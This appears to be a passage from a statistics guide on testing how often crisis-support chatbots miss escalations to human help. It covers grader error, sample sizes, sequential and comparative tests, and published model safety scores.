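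Reading only the conversations that the grader flagged is quick and finds real failures, but it can't find the misses that the grader overlooked. In the test of 1,000 conversations, a clinician would read 47 and confirm 18 misses. This removes the false flags and shows that the system missed at least 1.8% of these escalations. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, notes that unflagged cases often go unchecked in medicine too, because doctors usually do the confirmatory test only on people who have already tested positive.

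A better plan is to read every flagged conversation plus a random sample of the unflagged ones. The table compares it with purely random reading, for the same amount of work. It shows typical results for a system that missed 20 of the 1,000, and the upper bounds apply to the rate in these 1,000 conversations:

| What the clinician reads | Total read | Real misses found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
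| 147 at random | 147 | 3 | 5.2% |
| 47 flagged, 100 unflagged | 147 | 18 | 4.6% |
| 347 at random | 347 | 7 | 3.8% |
| 47 flagged, 300 unflagged | 347 | 18 | 2.7% |

For the second row, a sample of 100 with no misses has an upper bound of 2.95%, which means up to 28 misses among the 953 unflagged conversations. Adding the 18 confirmed misses gives up to 46 in 1,000.

Reading the flags finds many more real failures for the developer to fix. It tightens the upper bound much less, because most of the remaining uncertainty is in the unflagged conversations. The plan can also backfire, because in one test out of five the sample of 100 will include at least one of the two overlooked misses, and finding one raises the bound to 6.2%. With a sample of 300 unflagged conversations, finding one raises the bound only to 3.3%, which is still lower than with random reading.

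A developer can also measure sensitivity by creating misses on purpose, for instance by deleting the part with the hotline from conversations in which the system escalated. Making 60 of these could take an afternoon. If the grader caught 54, its sensitivity would probably be between 80% and 96%, a far narrower range than ten known misses can give. But a reply with a passage deleted may be easier to spot than a warm, fluent reply that never mentions help, so this estimate is probably too high.

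### When clinicians disagree

All of these methods treat the human verdict as correct, but people make mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, including eight that both identified. They disagreed on another eight, and in seven of those, one annotator had caught a real defect that the other missed.

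False flags by human reviewers also affect the measured rate. If a reviewer wrongly marks 1 in 100 successful escalations as a miss, about a third of 40-conversation tests would report at least one miss even if the system were perfect. Two people should therefore read each conversation separately, and a third person should settle disagreements.

The best evidence on how clinicians grade crisis conversations comes from *DistressBench*, which the data company Scale AI released in October 2026. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related crises. Each conversation has its own weighted yes-or-no criteria, about ten on average. Three language models grade every reply by majority vote. Of 25 models tested, the best met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median met 71.4%.

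The main finding is that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it failed at least one criterion about directing the person to help.

That figure is not a missed-escalation rate. The researchers reviewed 200 of the conversations in the gap and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though it might have been a general hotline where the clinician wanted a specific service. Only 5.5% offered no route at any point, or about 2% of the conversations where the model recognised the crisis. In 12.5% of the 200, the model offered a route early on but not in its final reply, and counting those as misses too raises the rate to about 6%. The same replies therefore give a rate of 35%, 6% or 2%, depending on what counts as a failure.

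To check the grading models, three clinicians independently judged replies to 75 of the conversations. Their agreement was lowest, at 75.1%, on whether a reply had identified the person's distress. It was 89.5% on whether the reply offered the right resources.

Clinicians agreed on identification slightly more often when the user only hinted at distress (79.3%) than when the distress was open (74.0%). Criteria that quoted the user's exact words did no better than the rest, so neither subtle distress nor vague wording explains the disagreement. The researchers trace it to their instructions, which didn't say whether a reply has to *name* the danger or can show recognition of it by acting. A reply that gives a suicide hotline without mentioning suicide would fail under the first reading and pass under the second. One sentence in the instructions could settle this, so some of the disagreement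 is avoidable. The finding also suggests that testers should ask graders whether the reply directed the person to help, which is easier to check than whether it showed recognition of the danger.

The clinicians also rated 492 individual replies for safety, but their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa about 0.03). On the criteria for final replies in the same conversations, kappa was 0.64. The researchers withdrew the per-turn ratings and make no claims about when in a conversation a model starts to fail. These results are another reason to prefer one verdict per conversation and to be cautious about publishing failure rates by turn. They don't prove that single turns are impossible to grade, because the two tasks used different questions and scales.

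Kappa can be low for rare failures even when agreement is high, because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is very high when nearly all verdicts are the same. Clinicians agreed on 92.8% of the criteria about disclaimers, which replies seldom met, but kappa was only 0.27. The grader from the start of this section, which is right for 96.9% of conversations, has a kappa of only 0.52. A report on missed escalations should therefore print the four counts used to calculate agreement and kappa: misses flagged, misses overlooked, successes passed and successes wrongly flagged.

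The three grading models agreed with the clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. Even so, scores fell by 4.5 percentage points on average when the researchers replaced all three with different models. The ranking of the 25 systems hardly changed, but a shift of that size might invalidate a claim that a system misses fewer than 5% of escalations.

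## How many conversations does a safety claim need?

A developer planning a test should start from the claim it is meant to support and work back to the number of conversations. For missed escalations, the claim usually has the form "the missed-escalation rate is below *p*₀, with 95% confidence", where *p*₀ is the limit. If the test allows no misses, the zero-miss bound gives the size directly:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p₀)

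The result, rounded up, is the number of escalation-required conversations:

| Claimed limit | Conversations needed, none missed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Version A has 40 conversations, 19 fewer than the 5% claim needs. Even at 90% confidence, the claim would need about 45, the number *CORE-RL* (2026) gives for certifying that a simulated robot fails in fewer than 5% of its runs.

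*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same sizes for AI safety tests: 299 prompts for a 1% limit and 2,995 for 0.1%. Kaur examined eight widely used safety test sets. Seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has 2,100, so none could support a 0.1% claim. The paper is a preprint by one researcher at a security company, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

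### Plans that allow a few misses

A test that allows no misses often fails good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 1%, one-fifth of the 5% limit in the claim, has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 conversations without a miss.

A larger test can allow some misses and still support the same claim. For each number of allowed misses, *c*, the developer finds the smallest *n* at which a system with a true rate of exactly 5% would miss *c* or fewer in at most 5% of tests. All four plans below meet that condition, but they treat good systems very differently:

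| Misses allowed | Conversations | Pass chance at a true rate of 0.5% | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 92% | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 98% | 87% | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 99% | 93% | 63% |

Missing two people in crisis in 124 conversations is no weaker as evidence of a low miss rate than missing none in 59. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence by comparing how probable a result is at two true miss rates, one half the other. A result of 0/59 is 4.6 times as probable at a true rate of 2.5% as at 5%, and a result of 2/124 is 5.9 times as probable.

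### Choosing between the plans

Any pass/fail test carries two risks. It can pass a system whose miss rate is too high, and it can fail one whose rate is low enough. The 95% confidence level limits only the risk of passing a bad system. To limit both, the developer has to settle four numbers before the test:

1. the rate that would be unacceptable, such as 5%
2. the largest acceptable chance of passing a system with that rate, usually 5%
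3. the rate the system probably has, or should have, such as 1%
4. the largest acceptable chance of failing a system with that lower rate, such as 20%

With these numbers, the developer chooses the first plan in the table that passes the good system often enough, which allows two misses in 124 conversations. If the system's true rate is more likely to be 2%, none of the four plans passes it often enough, and the smallest plan that passes it at least 80% of the time allows six misses in 234 conversations. More conversations are needed as the true rate gets closer to the limit, because telling a system just under the limit from one just over it takes much more evidence. *CORE-RL* describes the same growth.

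The 5% risk of passing an unsafe system is a convention, and Kaur offers a way to replace it with a judgment about the harm from each kind of error. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The test result then has to be at least 100 times as likely under the safe rate as under the unsafe one. If those rates are 2.5% and 5%, that takes 178 conversations without a miss, three times as many as the conventional test. The regulator has to state the judgment about harm openly, but the number of conversations also depends on the starting odds and on which two rates the regulator compares.

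### From 59 conversations to a full test set

All of these sizes count only conversations that require escalation. If one conversation in three requires it, as in the example, a test set needs 177 conversations to include 59 that do, and 372 to include 124. The other two-thirds can be used to measure over-escalation.

If the developer samples conversations from real use and labels them afterwards, the number that require escalation varies by chance. A sample of 177 would contain at least 59 such conversations only about half the time, and the developer would need about 210 to be 95% sure of getting enough. If only one real conversation in 1,000 requires escalation, the developer would have to label about 59,000 to find 59.

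The formula also assumes independent conversations. If the developer writes five variants of each scenario and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the developer needs 177 escalation-required conversations instead of 59. At that correlation, no number of variants would be enough with fewer than 30 scenarios. Writing 59 different scenarios with one conversation each is safer and probably less work.

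Extra runs of the same conversation don't count towards the 59 either. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three runs per prompt when testing whether models refuse harmful requests. In its data, a single run of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict of 20 runs for only 92.5% of prompts. This recommendation is about how reliably a test classifies each prompt, not how many prompts a claim needs. A majority verdict can also hide failures, because a conversation would count as safe even if the system missed the escalation in eight of 20 runs.

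Grading errors further raise the number of conversations needed. If the grader catches 90% of misses, the developer has to show that the rate of flagged misses is below 4.5%, which takes 66 clean conversations instead of 59. False flags can make even a perfect system fail the test, so people also need to check every flag before it counts.

A safety claim about a subgroup needs enough conversations from that subgroup. Suppose the 59 conversations cover suicidal thoughts, overdoses, chest pain and domestic violence about equally. With no misses, the upper bound for each group of 15 is 18%. Lowering that bound to 5% for all four groups takes 59 conversations per group, or 236 in total, again with no misses.

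If the developer will release the system only when all four groups pass, each group can use the ordinary 5% level, because a system that is unsafe for one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. But a system with a true rate of 1% in every group would pass all four tests only 9% of the time. With 124 conversations per group and up to two misses allowed in each, it would pass 58% of the time. If the developer instead plans to announce whichever groups pass, each of the four tests could produce a false claim. Dividing the 5% risk by four keeps the overall risk at 5% and requires 86 clean conversations per group.

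The mix of groups also affects the overall rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which describes a method for planning AI tests, suggests reweighting results by how often each kind of case should occur in real use. This makes the estimate more relevant but can give a few conversations a lot of influence. If half of real crises were overdoses and only five of the 59 test conversations were, those five would carry half the weight in the overall rate.

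### Planning for a narrow interval or for finding failures

Some developers want an estimate of a given precision instead of a pass or fail. The usual method takes the normal interval and solves for the sample size that makes its half-width equal to *d*:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* uses nearly this formula, and counts a test as passed if the observed rate is more than the half-width *d* below the limit. For an expected rate of 1% and a half-width of one percentage point, the formula gives about 380 conversations.

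However, as Bowyer and colleagues warned, the normal interval is unreliable for small tests, so a plan based on it is unreliable too. If the system misses four of the 380, Wilson's interval runs from 0.4% to 2.7%. The upper end, which matters most for safety, is 1.6 points above the observed rate instead of one. If the developer expects no misses at all, the formula gives a sample size of zero. A better method is to list the miss counts that seem likely, calculate Wilson's interval for each, and increase *n* until every interval is narrow enough.

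Other tests are meant to find failures so that the developer can fix them. The same equation as before gives the number of conversations these tests need. A system with a true missed-escalation rate of 5% has a 95% chance of missing at least one escalation in 59 conversations, and an 80% chance in 32. If the true rate is 1%, an 80% chance requires 161 conversations.

The two kinds of test use the same equation but select conversations in opposite ways. When looking for failures, a tester should choose the conversations most likely to cause them and adjust the selection after each discovery. To support a bound, the tester has to decide how to select conversations before testing starts, because the bound applies only to the kind of conversation sampled. Misses found in a search for failures are useful for repairs, but dividing their number by the number of attempts doesn't estimate how often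 ordinary users would encounter one.

A developer may also want to know whether the search has found every kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies the probability that the next session produces a new kind of failure. It counts a failure as new if existing fixes would not address it. To adapt the zero-miss formula to this question, the developer finalizes the list of known kinds of failure, then runs 59 fresh, independent conversations. If none produces a kind missing from the list, the probability that a conversation produces a new kind is below 5% at 95% confidence, even if some conversations produced known kinds.

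### Adding conversations until the result looks good

Version B's two misses in 40 conversations don't support a claim that its miss rate is below 5%. Its developer might add conversations, recalculate the upper bound after each one, and stop when the bound drops below 5%. With no further misses, that would take 84 more conversations, for a total of two misses in 124.

A claim based on two misses in 124 conversations is sound if the developer planned from the start to run 124 and allow up to two misses, but not if they would have stopped at the first good result. The upper bound on the miss rate first drops below 5% at 59 conversations with no misses, 93 with one, 124 with two and 153 with three. Checking after every conversation therefore gives the system a chance to pass at each of these four points, rather than only at 124.

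A system with a true rate of exactly 5% has a 4.8% chance of having passed after 59 conversations, 7.5% after 93, 9.3% after 124 and 10.6% after 153. The last figure is already twice the stated risk. If the developer kept testing indefinitely, the chance would approach 100%, though very slowly.

A developer can check after every conversation and keep the guarantee by using a stricter rule. The rule below is a one-sided version of the sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945, which Chang calls the standard tool for deciding between two rates specified in advance. It compares the unacceptable rate of 5% with a hoped-for rate of 1%:

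1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each successful escalation, multiply the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.
3. After each miss, multiply it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
4. Pass the system if the score reaches 20.

The score measures how much more probable the results so far are at a true rate of 1% than at 5%. If the true rate is 5% or more, the expected score never rises above 1, so the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The rule requires more conversations than the ordinary bound at every step:

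| Misses so far | Ordinary bound drops below 5% | Sequential rule passes the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |

Each miss adds 40 conversations to the test. Suppose the developer sets a maximum of 153 conversations and fails the system at the third miss. A system with a true rate of 1% then passes 84% of the time and needs just under 100 conversations on average. The fixed plan of 124 conversations passes the same system 87% of the time but can never pass it early. The sequential rule makes sense when each conversation is expensive to run or grade. The conversations must be in random order, because a test that starts with the easy ones could pass a system before reaching the hard ones.

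### Retesting after a fix

Most developers who find a miss will want to fix it, and then they have a new system to test. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) addresses this problem for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The utility company wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. If the software failed once, the engineers would have to find and remove the fault, and the regulator would have to decide how long the next test should be.

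Repeating the original test ignores the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes, so it is less strict than it seems. Littlewood and Wright point out that any system will eventually pass if the tester repeats the test often enough, even if nobody fixes anything. If a chatbot misses 5% of escalations, a developer who keeps running fresh sets of 59 conversations has a 50% chance of getting a set with no misses by the fourteenth try.

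They propose counting all demands since testing began and raising the required total with each failure. Using a uniform prior, they require 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 with one and 8,402 with two. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, testing must continue for another 5,635 demands without a failure, which is more than the 4,602 originally required. If it comes after demand 2,033, fewer than 4,602 further demands are needed, because the long run of earlier successes outweighs the failure.

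The rule assumes that a fix never makes the system worse. That is doubtful for a chatbot, because retraining it or rewriting its instructions can change its behaviour in any conversation. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and results from earlier versions of machine-learning software probably can't be carried over. The rule is also Bayesian, so it does not guarantee that a system at the limit will pass only 1% of the time over repeated attempts.

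A simpler approach for chatbots is to decide in advance how many attempts to allow and divide the 5% risk among them. With two attempts, each needs 72 conversations without a miss. The second attempt needs new conversations, because the developer has changed the system in response to the old ones.

### Can testing alone show a very low rate?

Suppose a service has 10,000 crisis conversations a year. To claim that it misses fewer than one escalation a year on average, the developer would have to show a miss rate below 0.01%, which takes nearly 30,000 test conversations with no missed escalations. Showing a rate below 0.001% takes nearly 300,000.

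In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the classic argument that testing cannot demonstrate extremely high reliability. Their main example was the rule that critical systems in civil aircraft should have a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

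Suppose software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the analyst has no other information about it. With the prior that Littlewood and Strigini use to represent ignorance, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so a period without failures gives only even odds of another failure-free period of the same length. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the tester would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

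The same reasoning applies to conversations. With a uniform prior, version A's 40 successes give it a 51% chance of handling the next 40 crises without a miss, and a 0.4% chance of handling the next 10,000 without one.

Littlewood and Strigini found that evidence other than testing also falls short. A company's record of building reliable products helps, but if all eight of its earlier products met the target, the probability that the ninth will is only 9/10 under a uniform prior. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the software, which may not match the real world. Combining several kinds of evidence strengthens a claim somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

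### Prior evidence, simulation and backup systems

The most developed reply uses evidence from before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. The analyst doesn't have to choose a whole prior distribution, only a probability *θ* that the system already meets some ambitious goal *ε*. The method then finds the prior that fits this belief and gives the *least* confidence in the claim. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p*₀ is at least

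θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)^n]

The standard method requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a car is as safe as human drivers. The formula that includes the analyst's prior confidence requires 69 million miles if the analyst is 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the analyst is only 10% confident. For a chatbot with a claimed limit of 1% and a goal of 0.01%, the standard method requires 299 conversations without a missed escalation. The formula would require 76 if the analyst is 90% confident that the chatbot meets the goal, and 517 if the analyst is 10% confident.

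The saving depends on having good reasons for the 90%. For a car, Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of the confidence could come from a simple emergency-stop system that engineers can verify separately. It is hard to think of similar grounds for being 90% sure that a new language model misses fewer than one escalation in 10,000. The method also can't support a claim that the rate is below the analyst's initial goal, and failures greatly increase the amount of testing it requires. After 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles for a claim that the standard method supports with 5 billion.

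Evidence from earlier versions helps less than one might expect. Suppose the old car has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the analyst is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new car still needs 19 million miles of its own. If the analyst is only 80% sure, the new car needs about 170 million, more than the old car did.

Test results are harder to interpret when the tests may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that in some cases a test with no failures then gives less confidence than a test with a few. A long run without failures can come from a reliable system, but also from an unreliable one whose failures come in clusters that the test happened to miss. Salako and Zhao also find that if the assessor starts with too little confidence, even favourable results eventually reduce it.

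Another reply is that simulation makes very large tests affordable. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster computers have made much longer tests possible, but add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and judges every result correctly. If a developer had one language model play 300,000 people in crisis and another grade the replies, a grader with a false-flag rate of only 0.1% would produce about 300 false alarms, and nobody would know how many real misses it overlooked. Kaur adds that a clean result on simulated users puts no limit on the failure rate with real users unless there is reason to think the two groups are alike.

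Littlewood and Strigini also correct readers who credit them with a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They never gave one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do. They disagree with engineers who want to abandon failure probabilities as self-delusion, and with those who cite the 1993 paper to justify certifying aircraft software without failure probabilities. Deciding which engineering practices make accidents rare enough still requires reasoning about probability.

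Developers can also release a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for self-driving cars that restricts early deployment and gradually allows longer periods of use as evidence of safe driving accumulates. A chatbot company could do the same by starting with a small group of users and having clinicians read their conversations. The drawback is that some of the evidence comes from real people in crisis.

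The remaining option is to rely less on the software. The reactor software was held to a more lenient limit, one failure in 1,000, because it had a simple backup that used no software. A chatbot could also have a backup, a separate program that checks for signs of crisis and displays a helpline. If the chatbot and the program each missed 5% of crises independently, both would miss only 0.25%, and two tests of ordinary size could support a claim that neither could support alone.

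The weak point is the assumption that the chatbot and the backup fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Running several versions together improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. The father's letter about the insurance papers is probably one of these inputs. A backup program that looks for explicit mentions of suicide would miss it too, so the developer has to test the chatbot and the backup together on the same conversations.

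## When can a small test show that one system escalates more reliably than another?

Version A missed none of its 40 escalations and version B missed two. If they cost the same to run, a developer should release A. But this result isn't enough to claim that A escalates more reliably, because two equally reliable versions could differ by two misses by chance.

### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a 2–0 split of misses would be if two versions, each tested on 40 conversations, were equally reliable. It treats the total number of misses as fixed at two and divides the 80 results at random, 40 to each version. Version B gets both misses with probability 40/80 × 39/79, or 24.7%, and version A is equally likely to get both. The test's two-sided p-value is the probability of a 2–0 split in either direction, which is 0.49.

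Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If version A misses none of its 40 escalations, the p-value is 0.055 when version B misses five of 40 and 0.026 when it misses six. B would therefore have to miss at least 15% of its escalations for the difference to be significant in this test.

### Testing both versions on the same conversations

Fisher's test assumes that each version had its own sample of conversations, but the developer ran both versions on the same 40. McNemar's exact test is designed for this. It ignores every conversation in which the two versions did equally well and counts only the disagreements, where one escalated and the other did not. If the versions are equally reliable, each disagreement is a coin toss. When all *d* disagreements go the same way, the two-sided p-value is

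p = 2 × 0.5^d

Versions A and B disagreed on two conversations, both in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.5. Five disagreements in one direction would give 0.063 and six would give 0.031, so significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six, whether the test has 40 conversations or 4,000. If one disagreement goes the other way, significance requires eight in the first direction.

Pairing helps most when two versions tend to fail on the same conversations. Suppose one version misses ten of 40 escalations, and another misses the same ten plus six more. McNemar's test discards the ten shared misses and gives a p-value of 0.03. Fisher's test compares 10/40 with 16/40 and gives 0.23. When misses are as rare as version B's, the two versions share hardly any, so both tests give nearly the same p-value.

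The disagreements also have to be independent. Six that all come from rewordings of one scenario are closer to one disagreement than to six.

### How large could the difference be?

A p-value doesn't tell the developer how much better A might be, so a report should include an interval for the difference. In 1998, Robert Newcombe proposed a simple one that combines the two Wilson intervals. Write *d* for the observed difference, B's rate minus A's, and *l* and *u* for the lower and upper Wilson limits. The ends of the interval are

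lower = d − √[(p̂_B − l_B)² + (u_A − p̂_A)²]

upper = d + √[(u_B − p̂_B)² + (p̂_A − l_A)²]

Version A's Wilson interval is 0% to 8.8% and version B's is 1.4% to 16.5%. Together, they give a range of −4.5 to +16.5 percentage points for B's miss rate minus A's, so B could miss far more escalations than A or somewhat fewer. Newcombe's method for paired results gives the same range here because the versions had no misses in common.

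A Bayesian analysis can state the probability that A is better. With a uniform prior for each version, averaging the earlier formula for A, (1 − *p*)^41, over B's posterior distribution gives the probability that A is worse than B:

(39 × 40 × 41) / (80 × 81 × 82) = 12%

So the probability that A is better is 88%, or 93% with Jeffreys priors. This doesn't conflict with the p-value of 0.49, which measures how often equally reliable versions would produce a split at least this uneven.

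The 88% is the probability that A has any advantage, however small. With the same uniform priors, the probability that B misses at least five percentage points more than A is only 44%. The calculation also treats the two versions as unrelated. If B is a light revision of A, their true rates are probably close, and a prior that reflected this would move the 88% towards 50%. The result is still a good enough reason to pick A if the versions are otherwise equal, but not to advertise A as safer.

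### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose version B's true rate is 5% and version A's is 1%. A standard formula gives the number of escalation-required conversations each version needs for 80% power at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the power. To distinguish miss rates of 5% and 1%, the test set needs about 280 conversations that require escalation, compared with 59 to show that one system's miss rate is below 5%. If one conversation in three requires escalation, the full test set needs about 840 conversations.

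| True miss rates | Escalation-required conversations per version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | about 100 |
| 5% and 1% | about 280 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 5% and 2% | about 590 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |

The formula uses the normal approximation, so these figures are slightly too low. Fisher's exact test needs about 330 conversations per version for the second row. Running both versions on the same conversations requires writing only one set. In the best case, where B misses everything that A misses and more, McNemar's test needs just under 200 conversations, enough to make six disagreements, all in the same direction, likely.

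If one version misses 5% of escalations and another misses 1%, Fisher's test with 40 conversations per version would detect the difference only about 1% of the time.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equally safe

A test that almost never detects a real difference can't show that there isn't one. If the developer of versions A and B reported "no significant difference in missed escalations", the statement would be true, but readers might conclude that the versions are equally safe. The interval shows that B's missed-escalation rate could be 16 percentage points higher than A's.

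A similar p-value can also come with strong evidence that two systems perform alike. In a security test described in Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), an automated attacker made 2,800 attempts against each Claude model. Two succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 and five against Claude Opus 5, a difference that Anthropic calls indistinguishable from noise. Fisher's p-value is 0.45, close to the 0.49 for versions A and B. But if the attempts were independent, the interval for the difference runs only from −0.1 to +0.4 percentage points. The true interval is probably wider, since the attempts came from just 14 test cases, but unlike versions A and B, these two models can reasonably be called comparable on this test.

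To claim that a new version is as safe as the old one, the developer needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest acceptable increase in the missed-escalation rate. The developer sets the margin before the test and makes the claim only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference is below it. This rule requires evidence that the new version is safe enough, so a test too small to provide that evidence does not count as a pass.

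Suppose version B is cheaper and the developer would accept a miss rate up to two percentage points higher. B fails this non-inferiority test because the confidence interval for the difference in miss rates has an upper limit of 16.5 points. Even if both versions had missed 0 of 40, the upper limit would have been 8.8 points and B would still have failed. If both versions have a true miss rate of 1%, the developer needs roughly 390 escalation-required conversations per version for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with this margin.

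Someone has to choose the margin and justify it, because statistics alone can't determine it. For a service with 10,000 crisis conversations a year, a margin of two percentage points allows up to 200 more missed escalations a year. If each new version may be two points worse than the last, five updates could raise the missed-escalation rate by ten points without failing a test. Comparing every update with the same early version prevents this.

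### Choosing the best of several versions

Comparisons become less reliable when a developer tests many versions and reports the winner. If ten versions each have a true rate of 5% and their results are independent, the chance that at least one scores 0/40 is

1 − (1 − 0.95^40)^10 = 75%

There is also a 77% chance that the worst of the ten misses four or more. The charted results would typically range from 0% to 10%, and the best version would look clearly better than the worst, although all ten are equally reliable. Luck affects the top places in public rankings such as MedSafe-Dx's in the same way.

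In practice, the results would not be fully independent, because versions of one system tend to miss escalations in the same conversations. This lowers the chance that at least one version has no misses by luck. If all ten versions always failed together, that chance would be 13%, the same as for one version.

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of conversations and measure its missed-escalation rate on a separate set. If the winner was only lucky, it will miss two of the next 40 on average. A developer who wants to claim that particular versions differ must allow for the number of comparisons. Ten versions make 45 pairs, and dividing the 5% risk among them leaves 0.11% for each. McNemar's test then needs 11 disagreements in one direction instead of six.

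### Significant differences from small tests are exaggerated

A small test occasionally does find a significant difference, but the result can exaggerate the true difference. Suppose version A misses 1% of escalations and version B misses 5%, a true difference of four percentage points. With 40 conversations per version, the observed difference must be at least 15 points to be significant, which is nearly four times the true difference. Every significant result from this comparison therefore exaggerates how much better A is.

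In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call an exaggerated estimate a Type M (magnitude) error and an estimate that points the wrong way a Type S (sign) error. Both become more common among significant results as power falls. If the true missed-escalation rates were 5% and 4%, nearly one in five significant results from 40 conversations per version would favour the worse version.

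Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating both risks from a realistic guess at the true difference, based on outside evidence and not on the result. For a chatbot, the guess might come from earlier updates. If those updates typically changed the miss rate by a few percentage points, a reported drop from 15% to 0% is probably mostly luck, and the developer should repeat the test on new conversations before announcing the drop.

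### Anthropic's results for suicide and self-harm

In a post on user wellbeing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. A chart shows 95% error bars, but the post doesn't give the number of scenarios, so readers can't test the differences themselves.

Later results offer a clue to the number of conversations. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on capabilities and safety tests, with each major model, and two of the 2026 cards give margins of error for their scores. Solving the normal-interval formula for a score of 60% ± 14% gives about 47 conversations, and the other scores with similar margins give similar answers. All of these scores are even percentages, as they would have to be with exactly 50 conversations, and so are the three scores in the post.

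If the post also used 50 scenarios per model, the comparisons come out as follows:

| Comparison | Inappropriate responses | Fisher's p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 7/50 and 22/50 | 0.002 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 11/50 and 22/50 | 0.03 |
| Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 7/50 and 11/50 | 0.44 |

Under this assumption, Anthropic's claim of a significant improvement over Opus 4.1 is supported, more strongly for Opus 4.5 than for Sonnet 4.5. The eight-point gap between the two newer models could easily be chance, but Opus 4.5 also did better on a harder test, in which each model had to take over a real conversation that an older Claude model had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. The post doesn't give the number of conversations for this test either.

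The 2026 system cards continue the series:

| System card | Model | No system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | 94% ± 7% | – |
| April | Sonnet 4.6 | 76% ± 12% | – |
| April | Opus 4.6 | 64% ± 14% | – |
| September | Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 60% ± 14% | 94% ± 7% |
| September | Opus 5 | 69% ± 9% | 90% ± 9% |
| September | Sonnet 5 | 63% ± 10% | 90% ± 6% |
| September | Fable 5 | 58% ± 14% | 100% |
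| September | Mythos 5 | 54% ± 14% | – |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. The September card reports results with and without the one used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, claims a statistically significant improvement over Opus 4.6. With 50 conversations each, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0004, which is still significant after a correction for 100 comparisons. The card makes no such claim about Sonnet 4.6, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.02 for that comparison, even though the printed intervals overlap (one starts at 87% and the other ends at 88%). Intervals can overlap when a difference is significant because the margin for the difference is smaller than the sum of the two margins. Here it is √(7² + 12²), or about 14 points,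 and the models are 18 points apart.

For the April card, Anthropic also replaced its single grader with two, one for suicide and one for self-harm, after noticing delayed crisis referrals and replies that validated a user's reluctance to seek help. Opus 4.6 had scored 82% at release, and it scored 64% with the new graders. Some of that drop could be chance, but a stricter standard would lower the score even if the model's replies were equally good. Anthropic warns that scores for older models vary between cards because of such updates, so readers should compare models only within a card.

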